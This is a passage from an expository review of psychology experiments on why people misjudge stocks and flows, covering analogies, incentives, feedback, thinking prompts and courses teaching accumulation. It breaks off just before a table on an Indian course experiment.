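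| Follow-up | People | Climate task, first try | Direct question | Climate task, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about carbon dioxide | 74 | 26% | 54% | 24% |
| Question about a bathtub | 77 | 17% | 70% | 29% |
| Reading the bathtub analogy | 63 | 22% | none | 30% |

Many more people could pick out the rule than could use it. Guessing explains some of the gap. If everyone who did not know the rule had picked one of the four options at random, scores of 54% and 70% would mean that about 39% and 60% knew it, still well above the 17% to 26% who had just solved the climate task. The bathtub also seems to have made the rule easier to recognise, since the group given the tub question scored 16 points higher despite having done worse on the climate task. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100.

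Sterner and colleagues conclude that people know the rule and how to use it, but not when it applies. This fits the first two columns of results well. However, if people only needed a reminder, the direct question should have served as one. People who had just chosen the correct statement about emissions and uptake did no better as a group when they returned to a graph of the two. Picking the right statement from a list takes less understanding than seeing what it implies for a pair of curves.

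The gain of 12 points after the bathtub question was borderline (p = .08), and the gain of 8 points after reading the analogy could easily be chance (p = .31). These tests may have been too strict, because they treated the two attempts as if different people had made them, which usually makes a real improvement harder to detect. Either version of the bathtub could plausibly have helped a little, but about 70% of the people who read a full, illustrated explanation still got the climate task wrong minutes later.

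### Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub

People who only read an analogy may never work out which parts correspond. In *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub*, Guy, Kashima and colleagues therefore asked students to match the parts themselves. The students were given a story about an accident at a chemical plant, after which local residents had to run water through their bathtubs to flush the pipes, and a description of how carbon accumulates in the atmosphere. They then received a list of elements from the bathtub story and had to name the counterpart of each in the atmosphere, with water and carbon given as an example.

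The test was much simpler than the usual climate task. Students learned that human activities put about 7.8 gigatons of carbon into the atmosphere each year and natural processes remove about 3.1. They then marked, on a scale from 0 to 10, the emissions rate that would stabilise carbon dioxide by 2030. The answer is 3.1, because emissions have to equal removal. Guy and colleagues randomly assigned 100 students to do the task with or without the analogy, and with the two rates given either in text or on a graph.

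| Mean estimate (correct answer 3.1) | With the analogy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in text | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Rates on a graph | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The analogy brought estimates closer to the right answer when the rates were in text (p = .04). When the rates were on a graph, the analogy group did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Without the analogy, the average estimates were near the middle of the scale, as they would be if many students were guessing.

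A better average does not mean that most students understood. Among those who had both the analogy and the text, only 17%, or about four people, gave the exact answer of 3.1. None of those who had the analogy and the graph did, but students who knew that emissions must equal removal could copy the number from the text, while those with the graph had to read it off an axis. Guy and colleagues don't report how many students got the exact answer without the analogy, so the 17% can't be attributed to the analogy. The analogy also came with an explanation of carbon accumulation and a matching exercise, so theEFFECT of the bathtub alone is unknown.

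In a second study with 335 members of the Australian public, the analogy again improved estimates, and so did giving the rates in text. The two effects were independent this time, so the analogy helped even without the text. There was weak evidence that the analogy helped mainly people who had finished school. Text worked better than the graph in both studies, which fits the earlier evidence on verbal problems. The graph may interfere with the last step of the analogy by prompting people to extend its rising emissions line when they should be applying the rule.

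The choice of analogy also matters. Guy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Moxnes and Saysel, in which people had to set emissions for each decade so that carbon dioxide would level off. One group had to picture the atmosphere as a balloon that air enters through one hole and leaves through another. Another group worked with an air mattress for children to play on, with no mention of carbon dioxide. Every group set the inflow too high, but the mattress group came closest and the balloon group did worst, worse even than people with no analogy.

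The balloon analogy matches the atmosphere part for part, so a poor match can't explain why it failed. It more likely failed because hardly anyone has seen a balloon fill at one end while it empties at the other, so people have no rule for such a balloon that they could apply to the atmosphere. The mattress problem did better, but it replaced the carbon dioxide problem entirely, so its success doesn't show that anyone could apply the lesson to the atmosphere.

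### Comparing two problems with each other

A teacher can give students two familiar cases rather than one and ask what they have in common. Comparing a water tank with a bank account might help students notice that the water level and the balance both rise while more comes in than goes out, and then recognise the same structure in a store. In research on negotiation, people who compared two cases were about three times as likely to use the strategy the cases had in common. *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy* (Gonzalez and Wong, 2011) applies the method to the department store task.

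Each participant received two worksheets, one about a tank and one about an account, each with a graph of the flows. Each worksheet described when each flow peaked, when each flow exceeded the other, how this changed the stock, and when the stock was highest and lowest. Participants marked these points and sketched the stock. They then described how the two problems were similar, with the instruction to "use concrete details", and went on to the store task.

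The groups differed in which graphs they compared. The stock in the worksheets either followed the same course as in the store task, rising to a peak and then falling below its starting level, or took a different course. Separately, the graphs either looked like the store graph, with the same 30 periods and similar values, or looked different. In the first experiment, with 63 people, each person's two worksheets had identical graphs. In the second, with 83 people, the two graphs could differ. The table shows the percentage of people who answered each stock question on the store task correctly, with the question about the highest point first.

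| Worksheet problems | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same course, same look | 75% and 80% | 74% and 79% |
| Same course, different look | 50% and 58% | 57% and 52% |
| Different course, same look | 39% and 33% | 62% and 71% |
| Different course, different look | 46% and 46% | 60% and 40% |

The participants in the top row scored well on the store task after working with essentially the same graph. Their worksheets had stated when the stock, under a different name, was highest and lowest, so they had read the answers twice a few minutes earlier. To score full marks, they only had to notice that the graph was the same. Gonzalez and Wong acknowledge that practice may explain this group's success in the first experiment.

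The groups that saw different-looking graphs are a better test of whether people learned the structure. Across the two experiments, 19 of 35 people (54%) correctly said when the store was fullest after comparing problems in which the stock took the same course, as did 18 of 33 (55%) after comparing problems in which it took a different course. The shares who correctly said when the store was emptiest were 54% and 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

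Gonzalez and Wong draw a more hopeful conclusion from the 25 people in the second experiment who had sketched the stock wrongly on the worksheets. Among those who had compared problems where the stock followed the same course as in the store task, 67% and 75% answered the two stock questions correctly, against 23% and 31% of the rest. The researchers take this as evidence that comparison helps the people who understand least. But the group that did better included people who had seen the store graph and its answers. The researchers also selected all 25 people by how they did on worksheets that differed between the groups, which undoes the random assignment. Across all 83 people, whether the stock followed the same course made no reliable difference.

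Neither experiment included people who did the store task without worksheets, or who did the worksheets without comparing them. The worksheets also included the rule of accumulation, so even a clear gain would not have shown that comparison caused it. Only 62% of people in the first experiment and 70% in the second drew the stock correctly on at least one worksheet, although the page showed when it rose, when it fell and where it peaked.

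### Recasting carbon dioxide as debt

Newell and colleagues chose debt as their setting because people already have a rule about its flows and have to apply it repeatedly. Most people know that a debt grows as long as they spend more than they earn, and many have had to plan weeks or months ahead to bring one under control.

In the experiment, 75 students at the University of New South Wales each did one of three versions of the climate task, 25 per version. In the standard version, they saw a curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide that rose and then leveled off in 2100, while absorption stayed at 40 gigatons a decade. They tried to reproduce this curve by using sliders to set emissions for each of ten decades. In the debt version, the curve showed what someone owed over 21 weeks. The person earned $40 a week, the debt carried no interest, and students set the spending for the last ten weeks.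 If the debt grows by $30 in a week, the person must have spent $70. By the final week, when the debt stops growing, spending must fall to $40.

In the third version, hints linking the climate task to debt stayed on the screen while students worked on it. For instance, students were told that they "might find it helpful to think about emissions as the amount you are spending".

Newell and colleagues counted an answer as correct if inflow and outflow met by the end. Thirteen of 25 students (52%) solved the debt version, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) for the standard climate task and 7 of 25 (28%) for the climate task with hints. The gap between debt and climate is far too large to be due to chance. The benefit of the hints is less certain. A simple test comparing the 7 correct answers with the 2 gives p = .14. In their own analysis, which used the size of the errors, Newell and colleagues started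 from even odds that the hints made a difference and ended with odds of about 3 to 1 that they did. They also ran the three versions one after another over four months instead of assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The hints named the familiar case and matched its parts to those of the climate problem, so the student only had to apply the rule. If the groups were comparable, about 13 of the 25 students who got the hints could have solved the problem as a debt, but only 7 solved it as a climate problem. Of the 18 who failed, about 12 could not have solved even the debt version, and about 6 might have solved it but did not apply the same rule to the climate. These are rough estimates from small groups, but they suggest that better hints alone could not have got many more than half the students to the right answer.

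The debt version may also have succeeded because people think of debt as bad and of cutting spending as the remedy. They may have lowered the spending line out of habit, which gives the right answer on this problem, without working out what the curve requires. A savings version can test this explanation because savings, like debt, level off only when income and spending meet, but the thrifty habit is to keep earning more than one spends. A later experiment invited people to treat the task as managing savings, and its results suggested that the improvement with debt was a coincidence rather than the result of a better grasp of stocks and flows.

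The debt analogy could encourage a mistake of its own. In 7.5% of the explanations that Sterner and colleagues collected, people claimed that emissions must fall below uptake to make up for earlier excess. This makes sense for someone who wants to pay off a debt, but keeping the debt at its present size only requires spending to match earnings. In *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017) summarise research showing that the benefit of a climate analogy depends on its content, people's education and whether graphs accompany the analogy.

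### Whether policy preferences change

Researchers who compare the atmosphere to a bathtub usually hope to increase support for climate action as well as improve test scores. Someone who thinks that carbon dioxide levels will stabilize as soon as emissions do may see little harm in waiting, so correcting that belief should make them more willing to act.

In their first study, Guy and colleagues asked students which of three views was closest to their own: that climate change is serious and steps should begin now, even at significant cost; that steps should be gradual and low-cost; or that no costly steps should be taken until the problem is certain. Of the students who had worked through the bathtub analogy, 81% chose immediate action, compared with 52% of the others (p = .01).

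This is a large shift, but better understanding does not seem to have caused it. Students who wanted immediate action estimated, on average, that emissions of 5.2 gigatons would stabilise carbon dioxide, and those who preferred gradual steps estimated 5.1, so both groups were about equally far from the correct 3.1. The story of a chemical accident may have made the students more worried, or the extra reading may have made climate change seem more important. Students' preferences also depended on how the task presented the rates. Among those given no analogy, 69% favoured immediate action when the rates were in text, but only 35% did when they were on a graph.

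Newell and colleagues also collected data on attitudes, but so few students solved the climate versions that the researchers could not compare those who understood with those who did not. In Sterner and colleagues' sample, 93% of the 167 people who answered a policy question wanted strong action to cut emissions, which left almost no disagreement to explain. Most of them could not solve the climate task, so people evidently do not need to understand accumulation to support such action.

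## Incentives, feedback and prompts to think

Someone asked when the store was fullest can glance at the graph and pick the minute when entries most exceed departures, which is the wrong answer. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In those terms, this person accepted a System 1 answer without using System 2 to check it, and may know how to find the right one.

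If haste causes the errors, they should be easy to correct. A reward for correct answers should raise scores, because people would take the time to check. Scores should rise sharply as soon as people learn that an answer is wrong, because a careless person can usually find the mistake on a second look. A reminder of how stocks work should also help.

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) explain in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* that extra thought helps with reasoning problems in general only if a person knows the rule that solves the problem and recognises that it applies. Someone who doesn't will only apply the wrong method more carefully. On the store graph, a student who relies on the correlation heuristic will carefully measure the gaps between the lines and still name the wrong minute.

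### Giving people a reason to try harder

Cronin and Gonzalez tried to make students work harder by putting their reputation at stake. They told about half of 81 students that researchers would personally inspect their answers and use them to compare the university with other highly ranked schools. The students answered questions about Sterman's graph, which showed either shoppers in a store or dollars in a checking account.

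| Story | Told of the inspection? | Stock highest | Stock lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | No | 41% | 33% |
| Store | Yes | 33% | 33% |
| Checking account | No | 32% | 29% |
| Checking account | Yes | 43% | 43% |

Neither the inspection nor the story made a reliable difference. But with about 40 students on each side of the comparison, the study could have missed a gain of 20 percentage points. Cronin and Gonzalez also wondered whether the announcement had made anyone think harder. They did not measure effort, and relied on the success of similar announcements in persuasion research.

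Cronin and colleagues offered a more tangible reward, the chance to leave early. They set aside an hour for the task and told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as all four answers were correct. People rarely need more than ten minutes, so a student who got everything right at once would save most of the hour. On their first attempt, 16% correctly said when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. The comparison group was the 37 George Mason students mentioned earlier, who only had to answer once and scored 19% and 22%. Even allowing for the small groups, the reward is unlikely to have raised success on the "fullest" question by more than about 15 percentage points.

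However, students eager to leave could do well under this reward by guessing quickly and often, because the only penalty for a wrong answer was a walk to the experimenter's desk. A bonus paid only for a correct first answer would have better tested whether students could solve the problem when it mattered to them.

Evidence from other problems suggests that even a very large bonus might do little. In a Nairobi experiment described by Lawson and colleagues, Enke and colleagues offered people about a month's salary for correct answers to problems that people usually get wrong. Participants took much longer over the problems, but their success rate hardly changed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, it rose from about 35% to 48%. Lawson and colleagues think money helped there because most people already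 have the skills to solve at least one of the puzzles. The store task also takes only simple arithmetic, but people have to know what to add up.

### Marking an answer wrong

The students who wanted to leave early also provided a test of feedback. Each time they brought over their answers, the experimenter marked the wrong ones and said nothing more. The students then tried the same graph again.

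Few students corrected their mistakes on the second attempt, which suggests that the mistakes were not careless. Of the 27 who had been wrong about when the store was fullest, 4 (15%) got it right, and of the 28 who had been wrong about when it was emptiest, 4 (14%) did. These rates are about the same as on the first attempt, so learning of the error gave students no visible advantage.

Scores did rise over the following attempts. The table shows the share of the 32 students who had found each answer by each attempt. The last column is a calculation for comparison, explained below.

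| Attempt | Store fullest | Store emptiest | Guessing among six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 63% | 67% |
| 5 | 69% | 72% | 83% |
| 6 | 72% | 81% | 100% |
| 7 | 81% | 84% | |

Cronin and colleagues write that success reached 81% and 84% by the sixth attempt, but their table shows those figures at the seventh. The remaining students did not improve after that and were still wrong when the hour ended.

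With feedback, most of the students eventually answered correctly, but they may not have learned how stocks work, because a student can also find the answer by elimination. Only a few of the 30 minutes on the graph look like plausible answers. When students were asked when the store was fullest, 54% of the wrong answers were the minute of greatest net inflow, 23% were "can't be determined" and 15% were the peak of entries. A student who had tried all three would have few tempting wrong answers left. The next most noticeable point on the graph is where the lines cross, which is the correct answer.

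The last column of the table shows how fast this could work if a student had six candidate answers, picked one at random and never repeated a failure. Six is an assumption, chosen because it gives roughly the success rate of the first attempt, but the real scores stay fairly close to the column through the fourth attempt. Some students surely did work out the principle, but we can't tell how many from the scores because nobody gave the students a new graph afterwards. Feedback is harder to exploit in this way over many rounds of a simulation, where the right answer keeps changing. A later section covers that kind of feedback.

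Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021), in *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, recorded what people do when they learn they are wrong. Metacognition is monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking, for example by making a plan, noticing that it isn't working, or checking the result. Forty undergraduates in mathematics education at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul thought aloud while doing the store task and then the bathtub task, in which they had to draw the quantity of water. After each task, a facilitator said "correct" or "incorrect" and let those who had failed try once more.

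Six of the 40 students (15%) answered all four store questions correctly on the first attempt. Of the other 34, eight (24%) did so on the second. Some of the eight may have only corrected a flow they had misread, without learning anything about stocks, because more students had answered each stock question correctly on the first attempt (28% and 25%) than had answered all four.

The bathtub task gives better evidence of real correction, because a student can't find the right curve by eliminating a few wrong ones. Twenty students drew it correctly at first. Seven of the other 20 did so on the second attempt, apparently needing only to be told that their first answer was incorrect. All eight students who had left out the drain failed again.

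Students who recovered on either task could usually say what had been wrong with their approach. One realised they had concentrated too much on the peaks and troughs, and another proposed adding up the difference for each minute. Many of those who failed again repeated the same method, and some insisted that they had been right. Others looked for a slip in their arithmetic or drawing without asking whether they had understood the question. One student said, "I know the answer is not correct, but this is my answer." More effort is of little use to a student who already knows the answer is wrong but has no alternative.

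Aşık and Doğança Küçük also scored how well each student planned, monitored their progress and checked their answer. On the store task, 90% read the whole problem, but only 28% made a full plan and only 20% monitored their progress well. Most (90%) did not try to check their answer. Nine of the 11 students with a full plan eventually solved the task, which looks like a strong case for teaching people to plan.

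Much of that relationship comes from how the plans were scored, though. A plan counted as full only if the student proposed one of the correct methods, which were adding up the differences between the flows or comparing the areas between the lines. A student who carefully planned to look for the widest gap received a lower score. The planning scores therefore partly measure whether students understood accumulation, and can't show that better planning would have helped those who didn't.

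### Calculating a simple stock first

A reminder may do more if people have to use the rule than if they only recognise it. In another of their experiments, Cronin and colleagues gave 37 George Mason undergraduates a warm-up exercise with a graph showing 10 people entering a store and 5 leaving each minute for five minutes. The store started empty, and students wrote down how many people were in it at the end of each minute (correct answers: 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25). They then answered the four usual questions about a second five-minute graph.

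On that graph, 27% correctly said when the store was fullest and 38% when it was emptiest. Among 37 students who had done an equivalent five-minute problem without the exercise, the figures were 8% and 16%. Both differences were borderline (p = .06 and .07), and the two groups took part in different semesters, so the evidence that the exercise helped is only suggestive. Still, the result is more promising than that of Fischer and Gonzalez, whose questions about whether the store was filling or emptying left scores on the original task unchanged. Perhaps students benefit from working out how many people are in the store, and not just whether that number is rising or falling.

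Eighteen of the 37 students got the exercise itself wrong, and most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow.

| Result on the exercise | Students | Store fullest | Store emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19 | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 18 | 0% | 6% |

Cronin and colleagues conclude that about half the students had no knowledge of accumulation for a reminder to activate. The same students then got almost every stock question wrong on the next graph, where the wording was different. Their errors therefore can't be explained only by misreading the exercise, though some of them may have thought it asked how many people the store gained each minute.

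The large gap between the rows of the table doesn't measure how much the exercise helped, because students who could do the exercise presumably already understood more and would have done better on the second graph anyway. No one corrected the students who wrote a row of fives, so they were practicing the mistake.

The students in the top row had just calculated the number of people in a store for each of five consecutive minutes, yet nearly half still could not say when the next store was fullest. Keeping a running total when asked is easier than realising, unprompted, that one would answer the question.

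### Warnings and analytical questions

Other researchers have tried to prompt people to think analytically without mentioning stocks. In *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?*, Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015) tested two inexpensive interventions on 400 people. People who answered an analytical question just before the store task were more likely to answer the stock questions correctly.

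The conference abstract, *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, describes the increase as significant, but the journal abstract describes it as marginal, a word researchers usually use for results that just miss the conventional threshold. The journal's more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

A follow-up, *The Dual-Process Theory and Understanding of Stocks and Flows*, strengthens the case. Analytical questions again raised success on the stock questions, and roughly doubled it. The follow-up also covered three other ways of getting people to think harder:

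- asking them to justify their answer
- warning them that the task was difficult
- giving them information about cognitive biases and the value of analytical thinking

Only the warning produced a statistically significant improvement. If none of the three interventions worked, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least one would look significant, so this result needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, the warning may work by making people distrust their first answer, whereas asking them for reasons can lead them to defend it. People who read about biases don't learn which feature of this particular graph is misleading.

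The follow-up describes the gains as modest, which is fair even for a doubling. In other researchers' online samples, fewer than 20% of people usually answer the stock questions correctly, so doubling that share would still leave more than 60% wrong. General prompts to think seem to help a minority who can solve the problem but would otherwise answer too fast.

People sometimes also argue for such prompts on the grounds that analytical thinkers do better on stock problems, but the correlation can be very weak. In the first experiment of *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, 640 people chose between two graphs of growing totals and rated how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was 0.09, so the ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

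Even a strong correlation would not show that encouraging people to think analytically improves their answers. People who like hard thinking may have had more education, or have learned the relevant rules over years of solving problems. Getting someone to slow down for five minutes does not provide that education or practice.

Lawson and colleagues separated these possibilities in an experiment with 1,706 people. Participants first took the Cognitive Reflection Test and answered simple questions that showed whether they knew the rules of probability and statistics needed for later problems. At least a day later, they worked on those problems, such as whether a person is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The researchers randomly assigned them to work quickly, slowly, at their own pace, or for a reward, or to give a fast answer followed by a slow one.

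Hurrying people clearly hurt their performance. A reward helped a little, and the evidence that slowing people down helped was inconclusive. Performance differed between the fast and slow groups about as much as it did between people one point apart on the reflection test, which is scored from 0 to 3. With only the fast and slow groups to compare, this gap would have looked like a benefit of careful thinking, when most of it came from the harm of rushing. Knowing the specific rule for a problem also predicted success, even after accounting for people's reflection test scores.

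None of these problems involved stocks, so the effects may differ in size on problems that do. The experiment still explains why prompting people to think harder could have so little effect on the store task, because participants in most of the studies already worked at their own pace and many did not have the rule in mind.

### Forecasting before deciding

A prompt can also lead people through part of the reasoning the decision requires. In the second experiment of *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu asked 545 people to compare two running totals over 20 weeks. In one story, two countries had each vaccinated 2 million people, and participants chose which would vaccinate 75% of its population first. In the other, two music videos had each reached 10,000 views, and participants chose which was more promising to advertise.

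Both totals ended at the same height. One curve rose quickly and then flattened, while the other rose either in a straight line or more and more steeply. The flattening curve was always the wrong choice because its total was growing more slowly by week 20.

Before choosing, one group used a slider to forecast each total in week 25. Another group used the slider to report each total in week 19 from the graph, which took about as long as forecasting and required as close a look at the data. A third group did neither task. The percentages of correct choices below are calculated from the group sizes and test results that Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu report.

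| Story | No prompt | Reading week 19 | Forecasting week 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations | 49% | 56% | 76% |
| Videos | 58% | 60% | 72% |

People who made no forecast did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Forecasting improved accuracy by 27 points for vaccinations (p < .001) and 14 points for videos (p = .05). Reading values produced no reliable gain in either story. Forecasting was clearly better than reading values for vaccinations, but for videos the difference could be due to chance (p = .09).

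The numbers behind the video graphs show why the two prompts had such different effects. In week 25, the flattening curve would reach about 11,200 views, the straight line 12,500 and the steepening curve 19,500. Anyone who makes even a rough forecast like this has already ranked the options. In week 19, the order is reversed, with the flattening curve at about 9,700, the straight line at 9,500 and the steepening curve at 8,600. Someone who reads these values correctly sees the wrong option slightly ahead, and still has to ask how much each total gained in the last week.

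The forecasts didn't have to be accurate to help. In the vaccination story, only 19 of 42 people put their forecast for the steepening curve in the correct quarter of the scale. But someone who badly underestimates that curve will still choose correctly if they forecast a higher value for it than for the other curve. People's explanations fit this account. Of those who had made a forecast, 63% justified their choice by how fast the totals were rising, compared with 55% of those who had read values and 46% of those with no prompt. Fewer of the people who had made a forecast relied on the early part of the curve or on their own beliefs about vaccination campaigns.

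Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu point out that the pandemic may have inflated the effect. They ran the study in Turkish, when many people in Turkey distrusted official health data, so participants without a prompt may have ignored the vaccination graphs and relied on their own opinions. The decision came right after the forecast and used the same graphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would make a forecast the next time without being prompted.

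For stock-flow failure, a bigger limitation is that these graphs already showed the stock. Nothing flowed out, and participants only had to extend a running total rather than work out a stock from its flows. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu suggest trying the prompt on problems that require this, and expect that people would need to go through it step by step, starting with the flows.

On the store task, a prompt with the same close link to the answer could ask people whether the store will hold more or fewer people one minute after the one they chose. Aşık and Doğança Küçük note that looking at the neighbouring minutes is an easy way to check an answer, but hardly any of their students did it. In the 12-minute example, a person who chose minute 2 would see that 9 people enter and 8 leave in minute 3, so the store is fuller than before and the answer must be wrong. Repeating the question leads to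 the peak. The question also shows people why their answer is wrong, rather than just telling them that it is, and the same reasoning would apply to any other graph. The next section describes lessons that go further by confronting people with contradictions among their own answers.

This prompt would still work only for people who know how flows change a stock. The George Mason students who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 were asked directly for the number of people in the store, and had simple figures and as much time as they needed. They could not take the step the prompt requires, and would first have to learn it or have somebody do the sum for them.

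## Teaching the principles of accumulation

A student who thinks a store gaining five people a minute always has five people in it needs to learn how flows change a stock. System dynamics courses teach this, usually by having students tell stocks from flows, apply the net-flow rule, and sketch a stock from a graph of its flows.

### What students learn

One exercise in Sterman's course at MIT lists 15 quantities, such as a company's revenue, the calls on hold at a call centre and the United States trade deficit. Students label each one a stock or a flow and give its units. The units are a good guide, because a flow is always an amount per unit of time. The number of calls on hold is a stock because it is measured in calls, while the trade deficit is a flow because it is measured in dollars per year. Names are less reliable. In another exercise, a chip factory's "defect rate" is a stock. It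 describes how faulty the factory's output is at present, and it falls as engineers find and remove the causes of defects.

Sketching a stock takes more practice. Phuah, in *Can people learn behaviours of stock and flow* (2010), reduced it to three questions:

- Which flow is larger?
- Is the stock therefore rising, falling or staying the same?
- Is it changing faster and faster, slower and slower, or at a constant rate?

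Suppose a supermarket has 20 people in it and 3 leave every minute, while the number entering each minute falls from 7 to 6, 5, 4 and finally 3. More people enter than leave until the last minute, so the number inside rises. The gap between the flows shrinks, so the number inside rises more and more slowly, from 20 to 24, 27, 29 and 30, where it stays. Someone using the correlation heuristic would draw a falling line, like the line for people entering.

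### Why calculus is not enough

This kind of sketching is a graphical form of integration, the part of calculus that finds a total from its rate of change. All of the MIT students in the baseline study had taken calculus, but most of them got the stock questions wrong.

Sterman suggests several reasons besides the usual difficulty of applying a method from one subject in another. Similar errors about probability survive formal training in statistics. People may also match patterns automatically, whereas working out a stock takes effort. School mathematics may strengthen the habit of looking for correlations. His study did not test these explanations. A simpler explanation is that in calculus exercises, students are usually given a formula and told to integrate it, while the store task has no formula and doesn't mention integration.

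Mathematical knowledge seems to help somewhat. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* summarises work by Qi and Gonzalez, who found that Chinese students who knew more mathematics did better on stock problems. Sterman found no reliable difference between fields of study after controlling for students' other characteristics, but he could easily have missed one, because all his students had got into a highly selective course and only 3% had a humanities background. Technical training is clearly not enough, though. The 90 students in the Indian study all came from science, engineering or mathematics, and before any teaching fewer than one in five could say when the store was fullest.

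### Two class sessions at MIT

Sterman tested his own introductory course in autumn 2008. By the ninth class, students had spent two 80-minute sessions on stocks and flows, been assigned reading on the subject, and completed one assignment on it in groups of three. Later sessions often applied the same ideas to other examples.

Only one exercise in the assignment asked students to sketch a stock from its flows. In another, students simulated a national debt that grew only because the government borrowed to pay the interest. The deficit in this model always equals 7% of the debt, so the two curves have the same shape. This is the special case in which the correlation heuristic gives the right answer, so a student who did only that exercise might have trusted the heuristic more afterward. The chip factory exercise counters the heuristic better, because students have to work out that defects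 level off when engineers remove them as fast as new ones appear.

On the first day, 255 students did the original department store task. A week after the assignment was due, Sterman gave the drawing version as an unannounced, ungraded test. Each student received one of eight patterns of flows. Sterman compared 166 of their drawings with those that 282 students had made on the first day of the same course in 2007. The table shows the percentage of wrong drawings.

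| How the net flow behaved | 2007 class, before teaching | 2008 class, after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 21% | 15% |
| Rose or fell in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
| Followed a curve | 64% | 41% |
| All patterns | 46% | 25% |

The improvements overall and for straight-line flows are very unlikely to be due to chance. The small difference for constant flows could easily be due to chance (p = .62), but students made few mistakes on those even without teaching. The clearest gain was for the pattern in which the inflow started equal to the outflow and then rose steadily. For this pattern, 56% of students drew the stock incorrectly in 2007, compared with only one of 21 in 2008.

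The share of all students whose drawings copied the shape of the inflow or net flow fell from 32.6% in 2007 to 12.7% in 2008, while other mistakes hardly changed, from 13.5% to 12.0%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from fewer students making the error that the correlation heuristic predicts, as a lesson on accumulation should achieve. The heuristic remained common on the hardest pattern, in which the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the 20 students given this pattern, 12 drew the stock incorrectly, and 9 of those 12 copied the shape of a flow.

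Sterman did not assign students to the course at random, so the comparison depends on the two classes having started out alike. They had the same teacher and were similar in age, sex, degrees and work experience, but they took no common pretest of their understanding of stocks. About a tenth of the 2008 students had also attended his half-day workshop on climate change, where they practised this kind of sketching. Even if the workshop had taught all of them to solve the task, it would account for only about 4 of the 21 percentage points.

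Many students who took the first test never took the second, but this probably didn't distort the result. The course had too many applicants, and many of those who left were too low on the waiting list to get a place. The students who left had also done about as well on the first test as those who stayed.

More seriously, the result may not generalize beyond this classroom. The participants were highly selected graduate students who took the test in a course where they had just studied the subject. Sterman did not test them again after the course. He thinks even his own students had too little practice, and he expects shorter workshops to do little to reduce reliance on the correlation heuristic.

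### A 90-minute lesson

Some evidence suggests that a short lesson can work. Kainz and Ossimitz (2002), in *Can Students Learn Stock-Flow-Thinking?*, tested business students in a statistics course at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Four weeks later, the students had a 90-minute lesson on stocks and flows, with everyday examples and a discussion of common errors. Four weeks after the lesson, they took a second test with similar problems in different settings.

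The students improved on each of these problems:

- Finding when a stock was largest from a table of flows rose from 56% correct to 80%.
- Finding it from a graph rose from 14% to 67%.
- Drawing the inflow of water into a container, from a description in words, rose from 3% to 31%.

The drawing problem asked for the rate at which water came in, but after the lesson about half the students still drew the amount of water. Telling a stock from a flow can therefore be difficult even with only one container.

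Only 64 of the 94 students took both tests, but this is a smaller problem than Sterman feared. Kainz and Ossimitz calculated both averages from those 64 students, so weaker students dropping out could not have raised the second average. The gain would still overstate what the lesson could do for a whole class if the students who stayed were those who learned most.

Memory is also unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The second test reused some figures from the first in a different format, but eight weeks had passed and nobody had given the students the answers.

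A more serious problem is that the graphs may have differed in difficulty. In the first test, every student saw cars entering and leaving a car park, and 63% chose the morning hour with the greatest net inflow as the time when it was fullest. In the second, every student saw patients entering and leaving a hospital, and the greatest net inflow came on 1 January, at the start of the period. That is a less believable time for a hospital to be fullest, so fewer students may have made the same mistake. Without a group that took both tests but skipped the lesson, we can't tell how much of the 53-point gain came from an easier graph.

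### Mixed results from a longer course

Pala and Vennix (2005), in *Effect of system dynamics education on systems thinking inventory task performance*, studied a full 13-week introductory course. They ran three experiments, each using a different problem that students attempted before and after the course. In the factory problem, students had to draw what happens to production and inventory when orders change. In the climate problem, they had to draw what happens to carbon dioxide and temperature if emissions suddenly stop. Phuah reports the scores.

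| Problem | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| When the store was fullest | 38% | 60% |
| When the store was emptiest | 27% | 45% |
| Factory production and inventory | 81% | 73% |
| Carbon dioxide after emissions stop | 71% | 76% |
| Temperature after emissions stop | 31% | 24% |

The store scores improved, the factory scores fell by a statistically significant amount, and the climate scores showed no reliable change. The last two results are discouraging because students repeated the same problem in each experiment, which should have made a gain more likely.

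The three problems measure different things, however. The store task needs only the net-flow rule, while the factory and climate problems also require people to understand delays. A student could have learned the rule well and still failed to see how long a factory takes to respond to new orders. The factory and climate experiments also had no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without the course. The store experiment did compare students with the research methods class mentioned earlier, which improved less but was too different for the comparison to be fair.

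### Random admission to a course in India

*Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* reports an experiment with 90 students who applied for a course on modelling social systems at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi. A computer randomly chose which 45 to admit. The course provided 42 hours of teaching over five months, including work with simulation software, exercises and projects.

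Before the course, the two groups did equally badly on the stock questions of the department store task. All 90 students later drew stocks for the eight patterns that Sterman had used, with four patterns halfway through the course and four at the end. The percentages below for each set of four are averages of the scores on the individual patterns.

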